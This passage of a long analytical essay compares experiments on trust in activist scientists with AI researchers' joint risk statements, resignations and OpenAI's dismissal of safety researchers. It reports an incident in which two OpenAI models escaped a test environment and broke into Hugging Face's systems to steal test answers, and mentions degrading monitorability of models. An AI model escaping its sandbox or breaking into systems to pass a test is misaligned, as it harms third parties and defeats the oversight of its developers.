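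Their evidence on spillover is much stronger. All three groups reported how much they trusted environmental scientists in general, and the Bayes factor in favor of no difference between the groups was 38. Republicans showed no sign of a special backlash.

Fraser did not help the protesters either. People who read about him were no more opposed to drilling than those who read about a protest by citizens only, and they promised no more of a possible $100 prize to environmental groups. The researchers also found no clear rise in support for the activists. These results count against the idea that scientists add authority to a movement just by joining it. But participants may have paid Fraser little attention. Only 29% of those who had read about him mentioned a scientist joining or endorsing the protest when they summarized the article. Every version also quoted scientists on the climate, so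 even the citizens' protest seemed to have some scientific support.

Thürmer and colleagues compared activists with scientists who did not protest. In their first experiment, in July 2024, 491 Americans each read statements by two environmental scientists. One attended rallies and wrote to politicians, and the other gave lectures and interviews. Participants rated the activist as slightly less competent (5.44 versus 5.65 out of 7, *d* = 0.15) and slightly more hypocritical. They agreed with the two statements about equally.

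The second experiment, in September 2025, tested reactions to civil disobedience. Each of 636 Americans read about a scientist whom police had recently arrested at a railroad blockade and about another who taught and organized lectures. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the credibility of the activist's findings at 6.71 and the other scientist's at 8.15 (*d* = 0.54). They also trusted the activist's field less (5.13 against 5.52 out of 7, *d* = 0.25) and were less inclined to change their own behavior after reading about the activist (*d* = 0.23).

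The arrested scientist still scored well above the middle of the scale, so participants trusted this scientist less but did not reject the findings. Participants who did not consider themselves activists, the people the arrested scientist would most need to persuade, rated this scientist 1.8 points lower than the other one, compared with 0.8 points lower among self-described activists. The drop in trust was also smaller among people on the left and people who already trusted science.

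The two descriptions differed in more than the arrest. The activist was "urging individuals to take drastic action", while the other scientist answered questions with "evidence-based information". In the first experiment, the scientist who did not protest also claimed to speak "as a neutral expert". Some of the gap may therefore come from praise for the scientist who did not protest rather than disapproval of the activist.

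### Why the results differ

*Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* (Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and notes that findings often differ. The table shows the comparisons behind the main results. Changes are in standard deviations, so they are roughly comparable. Some are calculated from the published figures.

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | Change in trust in the source | Spillover |
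|---|---|---|---|
| Kotcher and colleagues | Six statements by a climate scientist | Loss only for nuclear power | None found |
| Beall and colleagues | Compulsory flu shots with no proposal | −0.27 | Not measured |
| Beall and colleagues | Solar rebates with no proposal | +0.21 | Not measured |
| van Sebille and colleagues | Advocating with neutral text on gardens | +0.18 | Not measured |
| Zhang, Trump supporters | Endorsement of Biden with new design | −0.85 (informed), −0.63 (unbiased) | −0.13, −0.16 |
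| Zhang, Biden supporters | The same | +0.11, +0.05 | +0.05, +0.02 |
| Dablander and colleagues | Joining a protest with endorsing it | No clear change | None found |
| Thürmer and colleagues, first experiment | Rallies with public lectures | −0.15 (competence) | Not measured |
| Thürmer and colleagues, second experiment | Arrest with teaching | −0.54 | −0.25 |

Fraser had taken the protesters' side in every version that mentioned him. If people mark a scientist down for taking a side at all, joining the march as well may do little further damage to his credibility. Thürmer and colleagues explain the conflicting results this way. They say the same problem affected a 2024 experiment by Friedman, from which they borrowed the description of the arrested scientist, because it did not include a scientist who did not campaign. Friedman's students rated the arrested scientist 6.11 out of 10, not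 far from the 6.71 in the later experiment, but Friedman found no loss of credibility. However, Dablander and colleagues describe Friedman's experiment as including a scientist who taught, so the lack of a comparison may not fully explain Friedman's result.

It also doesn't explain the disagreement about spillover. One of Dablander's groups did not read about any scientist taking sides, and its members trusted environmental scientists no more than the others did. A more likely reason is how prominent the scientist was in each text. Fraser was a detail in a story about a protest, while the other text was entirely about the arrested scientist.

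Each of Thürmer's participants rated both an activist scientist and a non-activist one. This makes small differences easier to detect, because generous and harsh raters judge both, but it also invites comparison. A person might give an arrested scientist 8 out of 10 when judging them alone, but a lower score beside a scientist described as a diligent teacher. Newspaper readers rarely see such a matched pair, though they come close when a campaign's opponents put forward a calm expert of their own. An experiment that shows only one scientist may therefore underestimate how much activism lowers a scientist's standing in a dispute with rival experts.

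People in either party can like a policy such as a solar rebate, whereas endorsing a candidate shows the other candidate's supporters that the endorser opposes their choice. It is therefore not surprising that Zhang found much larger losses than Beall did. But the two figures cover different audiences, since Zhang's is for Trump supporters alone and Beall's is for everyone.

A survey of a mostly Democratic audience could find that *Nature*'s endorsement did not reduce average trust in the journal, even if the Trump supporters in that audience had lost a great deal of trust. Zhang's figures imply that in an audience divided equally between Biden and Trump supporters, average trust that *Nature* is well informed would fall by 0.37 standard deviations. If only 11% of the audience supported Trump, the small gains among the rest would cancel the loss and the average would not change.

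Readers may accept that a scientist has opinions like any other citizen but expect a journal, which decides what research to publish, to be impartial. This is plausible, but none of these experiments attributed the same endorsement to both a journal and an individual. *Science shouldn't be political* (2026) argues that scientists should generally avoid political involvement because it reduces public trust, and recommends ethics reviews before institutions take part. Zhang's results support caution about endorsements but not an equally broad warning about policy advice, which was harmless or even helpful in some of the other experiments.

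People's expectations of a source also seem to affect how much they trust it. In an earlier experiment that Beall and colleagues describe, a persuasive message increased trust among people who believed that climate scientists aim to persuade, and reduced it among people who believed that they aim to inform. This result and Zhang's finding about surprise suggest that an open advocate such as the Union of Concerned Scientists loses less trust by making another recommendation than a supposedly neutral body would. The union's critics may already trust it so little that their trust cannot fall much further.

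Where spillover occurred, it was smaller than the direct loss. Trump supporters' loss of trust in American scientists was between 15 and 25% of their loss of trust in *Nature*. In the arrest experiment, the spillover was nearly half the direct loss, perhaps because participants judged a single field rather than all scientists. Even a small spillover matters because it affects so many people who had no say in the decision. *Nature*'s editors could accept a risk to their own reputation, but their endorsement also put other scientists' reputation at risk.

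### An organization's record over time

These experiments measure reactions to one or two short texts, usually within minutes. They don't measure how scientists' organizations build their reputations over decades. The Union of Concerned Scientists, for example, has campaigned on reactors, missile defense and the climate since the 1970s. If each of ten campaigns lowered an audience's trust by 0.15 standard deviations and those losses never faded, the total loss would be 1.5 standard deviations, nearly twice the largest effect in the table. If people decided after the first campaign that the union was partisan and later campaigns didn't change their view, the loss would stay at 0.15. Zhang's finding about surprise supports the lower figure, but it comes from one journal and one endorsement.

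Researchers have studied advocacy by groups of scientists as well as by individuals. *How scientists' collective climate advocacy affects public trust in scientists* (Giles, 2024) introduces one study of group advocacy, which also looked at voting. Dablander and colleagues list it among the studies that found no loss of credibility. Scientists who speak together on one issue may differ from an organization that takes positions on many issues, raises money from supporters and sues the government.

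Participants also heard nothing from opponents, who can make an organization's advocacy much more damaging by publicizing it, as Robert Jastrow did with the union's miscalculations about laser satellites. Most people never hear about most reports and petitions, but experimenters guarantee an audience for every statement. They may therefore exaggerate the damage from an obscure statement and underestimate the damage from one that opponents keep bringing up.

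These experiments also leave out legislators and regulators, the audiences that mattered most in several of the campaigns since 1945. The atomic scientists won a second hearing from a House committee, and Henry Kendall and Daniel Ford cross-examined engineers before a board of commission employees. Legislators and regulators have staff who can check a technical claim, so they may care less about whether its author has been to a march, though they may care more if they belong to the party that the march opposed. Alabrese's journalists are the only professional audience in these experiments, apart from the scientists themselves.

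A fairly cheap experiment could fill part of the gap. Researchers could give everyone the same technical report from a real organization, after randomly assigning each person to read about none, one or ten of its past campaigns. The results would show whether losses of trust accumulate or level off. Some participants could also read about a case where the organization contradicted its allies, such as the union's 2018 support for keeping some reactors open. If that restored trust among people who disliked its politics, organizations would have a practical way to repair some of the damage.

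## AI researchers' public statements on risk, 2015 to 2026

AI researchers have usually warned about their technology in joint statements, whereas the experiments mostly tested reactions to a single scientist. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organized or promoted most of the best-known statements. Some also carried the names of celebrities, religious leaders, trade unions and campaign groups.

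### From a research agenda to an extinction warning

In January 2015 the institute published an open letter after a conference in Puerto Rico. The signers recommended "expanded research" to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". An attached paper listed research topics, such as how to verify that a program does what its designers intended. Few researchers had reason to object. The signers included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind; and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk also signed and drew much of the press coverage, although neither was an AI researcher.

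A later letter from the institute split this group. On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, it called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. Bengio and Russell signed, along with Musk, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The list eventually passed 30,000 names. Anyone could sign online, and the early list included forgeries, including a signature for LeCun, who said he disagreed with the letter's premise. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter, so critics could suspect that he wanted his rivals to stop while he caught up.

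Hinton did not sign the pause letter, and neither did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. All four signed a much shorter statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released on May 30. Its single sentence, 22 words long, was that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 350 people signed at first. The organizers kept it brief so that experts could voice this worry without agreeing on anything else. They also hoped to create common knowledge, meaning that people know others share their concern and know that the others know it too. A public list removes the fear of being alone, which may keep worried researchers silent.

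### Wider coalitions and company employees

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform all humans at essentially every mental task. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Other signers included Prince Harry, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who had advised the pope on AI. More than 100,000 people eventually added their names.

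The ban was to last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. Researchers had special authority only on the first condition. The prince and the broadcaster were as entitled as any scientist to an opinion on whether the public should accept superintelligence.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), a text about keeping humans in charge of AI, displays 42 organizations among its supporters. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and campaign groups such as Pause AI. The conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America are both on the list, which makes the declaration hard to dismiss as partisan. None of the 42 is a scientific society. Their support shows how widely people worry about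 AI, but adds no technical evidence that the worry is justified.

Only employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems, signed the next statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signers on the first day, July 28 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The count soon reached 1,171 and later 1,386. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Software engineers and project managers signed too, so the total is not a count of researchers.

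The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". They feared recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one, faster than people can understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask anyone to slow down.

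Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains why the signers thought such tools were necessary. A company that slows down alone may lose ground to less cautious rivals, so it would need a neutral way to check that the others were slowing too, under the same rules and at the same time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". He said they wanted to be able to slow down later if they had to.

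### Breadth and content

The requests differ more than the press coverage of "AI warnings" might suggest.

| Statement | What the signers asked for | Signers |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, January 2015 | "Expanded research" to make AI "robust and beneficial" | More than 8,000 |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | That labs "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 30,000 |
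| Extinction statement, May 2023 | That reducing the risk of extinction from AI be "a global priority" | About 350 at first |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | "A prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met | More than 100,000 |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | Keeping humans in charge of AI | 42 organizations, as well as individuals |
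| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | That the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI | 1,134 at first, later 1,386 |

The two statements of 2023 suggest that a specific demand can lose signatories. They appeared ten weeks apart and expressed much the same fear, but the heads of the three leading labs signed the one that committed them to nothing and not the pause letter, which would have stopped their work. Other differences may also have affected who signed, since the two texts had different organizers and Hinton had left Google in the meantime so that he could speak freely. But it is hard to imagine the executives signing the pause letter, whoever had sent it.

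A specific demand does not necessarily mean that fewer people will sign. The 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence drew far more signatures than the extinction statement, even though a ban is a drastic demand. But the leaders of companies trying to build superintelligence did not sign it. Specific demands seem to put off mainly the people who would have to carry them out. Those people's signatures add a lot of credibility, because people don't expect them to exaggerate the dangers of their own products.

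*Pacing the Frontier* avoided this problem by asking for something its signers' employers could accept. Signers could also add personal comments. By the time there were 1,171 signatures, 76 people had done so, and some went well beyond the shared text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI who later left, supported international measures but warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly to establish common knowledge, which the organizers of the extinction statement had also hoped to do.

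This arrangement kept people with different aims on one list, but an official cannot tell how many of the 1,386 would support an actual slowdown. Nolan calls the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". The request for tools could cover anything from a research grant to a treaty with inspectors, so a government could technically meet it while doing very little.

The 2026 request was still easier to act on than the extinction statement. A minister who fully agreed with the statement would have had to work out what to do about it, whereas the request named a government and gave it a task. The pause letter was more precise than either, specifying a duration and a threshold, but it was addressed first to companies that had strong commercial reasons to refuse.

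A small group can make more specific proposals because fewer people have to agree. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Few of the executives who signed *Pacing the Frontier* that month would likely have accepted a date like that.

An employee also risks little by signing when the chief executive or chief scientist has signed too. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, an online proposal, describes a more demanding commitment. Researchers at the leading labs would pledge to walk out together, but only once an agreed condition was met, so that nobody would have to leave alone. The tentative list of labs includes Alibaba and DeepSeek, both Chinese, and the proposal leaves open whether Western researchers would join without them. People who took this pledge would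 risk something they valued, as did the physicists who refused missile defense money in the 1980s. The proposal also argues that surveying researchers and collecting pledges would be useful even if the walkout never happened.

### What the rest of the field thinks

Signature counts are poor evidence of what a whole profession believes, as the climate petitions showed. Surveys can be better evidence, although they also have problems.

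AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 authors from six leading AI publications and conferences in the autumn of 2023, a few months after the extinction statement. Half of respondents gave a probability of at least 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Respondents were divided on how fast AI should progress. The Decoder reports that about 35% preferred slower progress, a similar share preferred faster, and 27% were content with the current pace. Those who wanted "much faster" progress outnumbered those who wanted it "much slower" by three to one. The extinction statement was therefore probably closer to typical opinion in the field than the pause letter was.

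Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scholarly association, had signed the 2015 letter but declined to take this survey, objecting that too many of the questions were framed around existential risk. The researchers randomly varied the wording of many questions, which can detect some framing effects but cannot correct for people who, like Dietterich, do not respond. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that critics have underestimated the method, but admits that a terse description of the 2022 survey may have contributed to misunderstandings.

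In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers, 71% of whom had doctorates, and found less alarm. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two roughly equal and 9% thought the risks greater. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% put existential risk first when asked the open question "What worries you most about AI?"

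*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's summary for the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, answers "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because someone who worries most about disinformation may still think there is a 5% chance of extinction. They could also sign the May 2023 statement without contradiction, since it called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, not the top one. The survey does show that public debate about extinction is a misleading guide to what most researchers worried about in 2024. The responses also predate the reasoning models that appeared later that year and much of the progress since.

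Researchers' opinions may have shifted since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The 2023 survey had instead asked which pace would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, so the two results are not directly comparable.

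A headline percentage is also weak evidence about a whole field without a sample size and a response rate. About 15% of the people invited to the 2023 survey answered it. If another survey had the same response rate and 55% of respondents wanted a slowdown, the share among everyone invited could range from 8%, if no nonrespondents wanted one, to 93%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is realistic, but even a moderate response bias could mean that less than half of those invited wanted a slowdown. If people who wanted one were twice as likely to answer as people who did not, the share among those invited would be 38%.

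*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) proposed surveying experts in the United States and China about the risks and the most promising remedies. It predicted that the survey would show many contradictory answers and no clear majority. Researchers could well agree that development should slow but disagree on how to slow it.

### Researchers who refused to sign

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in May 2023 that it was premature to worry about extinction. He wrote that it made no sense to discuss how to make superhuman AI safe until someone had a design for "even dog-level AI". This argument has become much weaker. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its models were writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) writes that current systems' abilities in programming, mathematics and research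 make recursive self-improvement, long an abstract idea, seem plausible.

Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's deep learning team, argued against a pause in 2023. He said that only governments could enforce one, and that letting them halt technologies they did not understand would set a terrible precedent. *Pacing the Frontier* partly agreed with him, stating that the world still lacked the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Unlike Ng, who saw government intervention itself as the danger, it called for governments to help build those tools.

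Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, whose research the pause letter had cited, complained that the letter distracted from harm that AI companies were already doing. They named the exploitation of workers, the mass copying of other people's data and the concentration of power in a few firms, and called for transparency rules. They were disputing priorities, so a legislator could accept their criticism and still fear a loss of control. The criticism may have been more of an obstacle to coalitions, because unions and civil rights groups care a great deal about those harms. The endorsements of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* suggest that this obstacle has since shrunk.

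In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change society gradually, as electricity did, because businesses and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They feared that restricting who may build advanced AI would concentrate power and make society more fragile. Their case is strongest for ordinary jobs and applies less clearly to AI research, because a lab can use a new model on its own code at once.

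### What happened after each statement

The 2015 letter had the clearest follow-up. Within days Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research, and in July the institute awarded grants to 37 projects. But Musk had attended the Puerto Rico conference, so the letter was probably not what persuaded him.

No major lab announced a pause after the March 2023 letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he also criticized the letter, and there is no evidence that it had changed his plans. European legislators drafting the AI Act wrote that they shared some of the signers' concerns. They later adopted rules for general-purpose AI models, which they had been debating before the letter appeared.

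Britain announced an AI safety summit about a week after the extinction statement. At the summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The statement may have helped bring this about, but Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei six days before its release and could have heard the same warning from them. The sudden success of ChatGPT had also already made AI a political subject.

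Of these statements, the call for a ban on superintelligence most closely matches a later bill. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to prohibit AI that surpasses human cognition and can resist being shut down. It would also halt the development of other advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules. The resemblance does not prove that the sponsors took the idea from the statement, and the announcement does not mean the bill will pass.

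*Pacing the Frontier* appeared just after a serious accident. OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the breach prompted OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier development. No statement had led a company to do this.

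White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Amodei published an essay in September urging companies to slow down, and that other major developers backed him. This went further than the July request, but the employees may not deserve the credit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already said at the World Economic Forum in January that they favored a slower pace, though both doubted that countries could reach an agreement.

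Governments gave them reason to doubt it. A Treasury official told Axios that "we can't pause" because the Chinese would not. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump resisted a slowdown for the same reason. China called the American companies' proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. These are strong objections to a pause by one country but weaker ones to the July request, because two governments that distrust each other have the most need for a reliable way to check each other's actions.

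Politicians who wanted regulation used the employees' warnings to argue for it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quotes a congresswoman who asked in November how many more of the companies' "engineers and scientists" would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress acted. She was relying on their credibility to support her case, although many of the signers had asked for less than she wanted.

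By then the campaigners and the companies had fallen out. On November 18 the Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which begins with the words "Experts agree". Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace two months earlier. On November 10, Conitzer had argued that researchers did not yet have clear frameworks even for thinking about how recursive self-improvement would turn out.

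## AI researchers as advocates compared with the nuclear and climate scientists

Most people who signed the AI statements went back to their jobs. A smaller number of researchers have resigned so they could speak, started their own organizations or appeared in other people's campaigns.

### Resignations and campaigns

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports his view that Anthropic was racing to build superintelligence because it believed itself the only responsible lab.

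Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that about 100 million people saw Coxon's posts. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026), a personal newsletter, reports 104 million views, which would mean fewer people, since some will have seen the announcement more than once. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon.

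Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his essay calling for a slowdown. Coxon may have led him to publish sooner, but there were other pressures that week. The Senate was investigating OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026).

Coxon made a specific accusation against named companies. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, had resigned that February with a public letter warning that the world was "in peril" from several crises at once. His letter also drew attention, but it gave legislators much less to investigate.

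Other researchers have spoken out without resigning. In September 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, released videos in which current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their fears. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of DeepMind, who put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, and Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI, who said the labs were racing "kind of blindfolded". Some participants also said their companies celebrated the people who built new models more than those who urged caution.

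Some researchers have founded their own organizations. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and started the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of runaway AI progress, in April 2025. That June, Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design safer AI systems. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which resembles the IPCC's assessments and makes no policy recommendations, and he signed the 2025 call to ban superintelligence. One person can honestly both assess the evidence and advocate a policy, but a government that dislikes the report can cite his signature to question its impartiality.

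### A lobby, an advocacy group and a closed conference

AI researchers' closest equivalent to a membership lobby is probably the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which individuals can join. Stuart Russell helped found it, and it held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. It is mainly an academic and international body, whereas the early Federation of American Scientists grew out of associations inside the bomb laboratories and concentrated on one bill in Congress.

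Employees of the AI companies are numerous enough to form an organization like the Federation of American Scientists. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni from October 2026, counts 394 OpenAI employees among the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*. Those employees have no elected officers, no way to take a new joint position when circumstances change, and no association to defend a colleague in trouble, the way the Federation defended Oppenheimer when he lost his clearance.

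Staffed advocacy groups are easier to find. The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and Palisade all employ people to study AI risk and publicize it. They resemble the later Union of Concerned Scientists but depend less on small donors. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received a single cryptocurrency gift worth more than $600 million. It therefore doesn't have to keep supporters alarmed with fundraising letters, but a large patron can become a liability, as Cyrus Eaton did for Pugwash.

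The nearest equivalent of Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of invitation-only meetings that began in England in October 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Russell and China's Andrew Yao have taken part. They talk in private and publish a joint statement. In Beijing in 2024, the participants compared their task with the contacts between scientists during the Cold War.

Many of the Western participants are academics, who know less about the most advanced models than AI companies' staff do. Wiesner could brief Eisenhower's advisers on American weapons policy because he helped make it. A professor who has not seen an unreleased model is less able to discuss how two countries might inspect one.

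AI researchers may also face a harder task than the nuclear scientists did. *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), an explainer from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, cites an expert who thinks slowing the AI race could be more difficult than negotiating the nuclear treaties. One reason is that governments owned the missiles, whereas an AI agreement would have to bind private companies, which do their important work on computers that are also used for ordinary business.

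### The three groups of experts compared

| | Nuclear scientists | Climate scientists | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main employers | Government laboratories in 1945, later universities and advocacy groups | Universities and public research agencies | AI companies, universities and nonprofits |
| What speakers could lose | Security clearances, grants, careers | Grants, jobs, time in court | Jobs, shares, access to unreleased models |
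| What they could gain | Influence over policy | Influence, research funding | Influence, nonprofit jobs, a higher value for their shares |
| Harm already demonstrated? | Yes for bombs; no for a large reactor accident when the union began | Yes, with the worst still to come | Yes for break-ins by AI agents; no for a lasting loss of control |
| Agreement in the field | Wide on what bombs do, poor on small doses and reactor risk | Very wide on the cause of warming, less on remedies | Many accept some risk of catastrophe; divided on its size and on slowing down |
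| Main opponents | Military officials, weapons laboratories, reactor builders | Fossil fuel companies, sceptical scientists, Republican officials | The White House, technology investors, researchers who think the danger is exaggerated or misdescribed |

AI researchers are in much the same position on demonstrated harm as the reactor critics Henry Kendall and Daniel Ford were in 1972. Kendall and Ford could cite small experiments that had gone wrong, but no power reactor that had melted. AI researchers can cite the July breach at Hugging Face, which is real evidence that agents will break rules to finish a task. It is much weaker evidence that people could permanently lose control of AI, just as tests on a nine-inch model core could not show what would happen in a reactor.

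The reactor dispute at least produced a method for estimating risk, because Norman Rasmussen's team could start from records of how often parts failed. Nanda's 10% is a personal judgment, and nobody has comparable records for AI that would allow a better estimate. Climate scientists are in the strongest position of the three, since they can check old forecasts against measured temperatures.

AI researchers also agree with one another less than climate scientists do. Judging by the surveys of 2023 and 2024, they can't give officials an answer as firm as the IPCC's on the cause of warming. Their warnings may still be right, and many people would want precautions against a danger this large even at a 5% chance, and some at much less. But the disagreement lets opponents quote distinguished researchers from within the field, while sceptics of global warming often recruited theirs from other fields.

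AI researchers also face a different kind of opponent. Reactor builders and oil companies mostly denied the danger. The heads of the leading AI companies say publicly that the danger exists but continue to build the technology. Critics therefore have to argue about what the companies do. President Trump, meanwhile, has called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

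### Whether company staff can be believed

The three groups differ most in their employment. Climate scientists generally don't work for coal companies, and critics accuse them of exaggerating to win grants. Many of the AI researchers who warn of disaster, by contrast, are paid to build AI.

Researchers at AI companies have valuable inside knowledge because they see models months before the public does and know which safety tests a company skipped. The Oak Ridge scientists were persuasive about reactor cladding because they also had inside knowledge, and because their testimony could only displease their employer.

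Critics suspect that AI companies welcome their researchers' warnings. Some argue that calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which impresses customers and investors. Others say the companies want regulation because large firms can afford lawyers that small rivals can't. Andrew Ng made this second charge in 2023. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

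The participants in Palisade's videos answered that their fears were sincere and not marketing. This alone is weak evidence, because a marketer would say the same. A speaker's incentives are better evidence. Suppose a warning raises a company's value by 1%. An employee with $2 million in shares gains $20,000. If the warning also carries a 5% risk of losing a job and future shares worth $1 million, the expected loss is $50,000, so the employee would do better financially by keeping quiet. A founder with $5 billion in shares gains $50 million and is very hard to fire. These figures are invented, but they suggest that marketing explains chief executives' warnings much better than those of their staff.

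It also suits some statements better than others. "Our technology could transform the world or end it" would work in a sales pitch, but the three researchers' October statement that "the monitorability of frontier models is degrading" would not, because customers would learn from it that the newest models are getting harder to supervise.

The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic planned to tell investors, before selling shares to the public, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies disclose risks to investors partly because investors can sue over omissions, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic was either advertising its technology or confessing to its dangers.

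The charge of favoring large firms is more plausible, because a company can sincerely believe in the danger and still prefer the remedy that hurts its rivals most. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, which Anthropic supported, is some evidence against the charge, since its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a company that already publishes safety plans loses little when the law makes others do the same. Support for a slowdown is more suspicious than support for a reporting rule, because a slowdown could preserve the leading company's advantage.

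Resigning removes only part of the conflict of interest, because a former employee may keep shares and still profit from the company's success. Kokotajlo gave stronger proof of sincerity when he refused to sign a promise not to criticize OpenAI, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After press reports, OpenAI said it would not enforce the condition. Researchers who move to nonprofits have a different conflict, because their new employers raise money from people who fear AI.

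Academics such as Russell avoid most of these objections, but they know less about unreleased models. A listener who wants both independence and inside knowledge has to combine sources, for example by checking whether an outside evaluator with access to a company's records confirms what its staff say.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, was at the center of the dispute over Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026. The news broke on October 1. OpenAI had brought in METR to examine the Hugging Face breach, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the breach, and Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR. Wang helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to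 use. She had also coined the term "pacing", which the July petition made popular.

OpenAI said it had "parted ways" with the three safety researchers because they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), OpenAI also described a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, but it did not disclose what they were.

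The researchers gave more detail:

- Korbak said he was told, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
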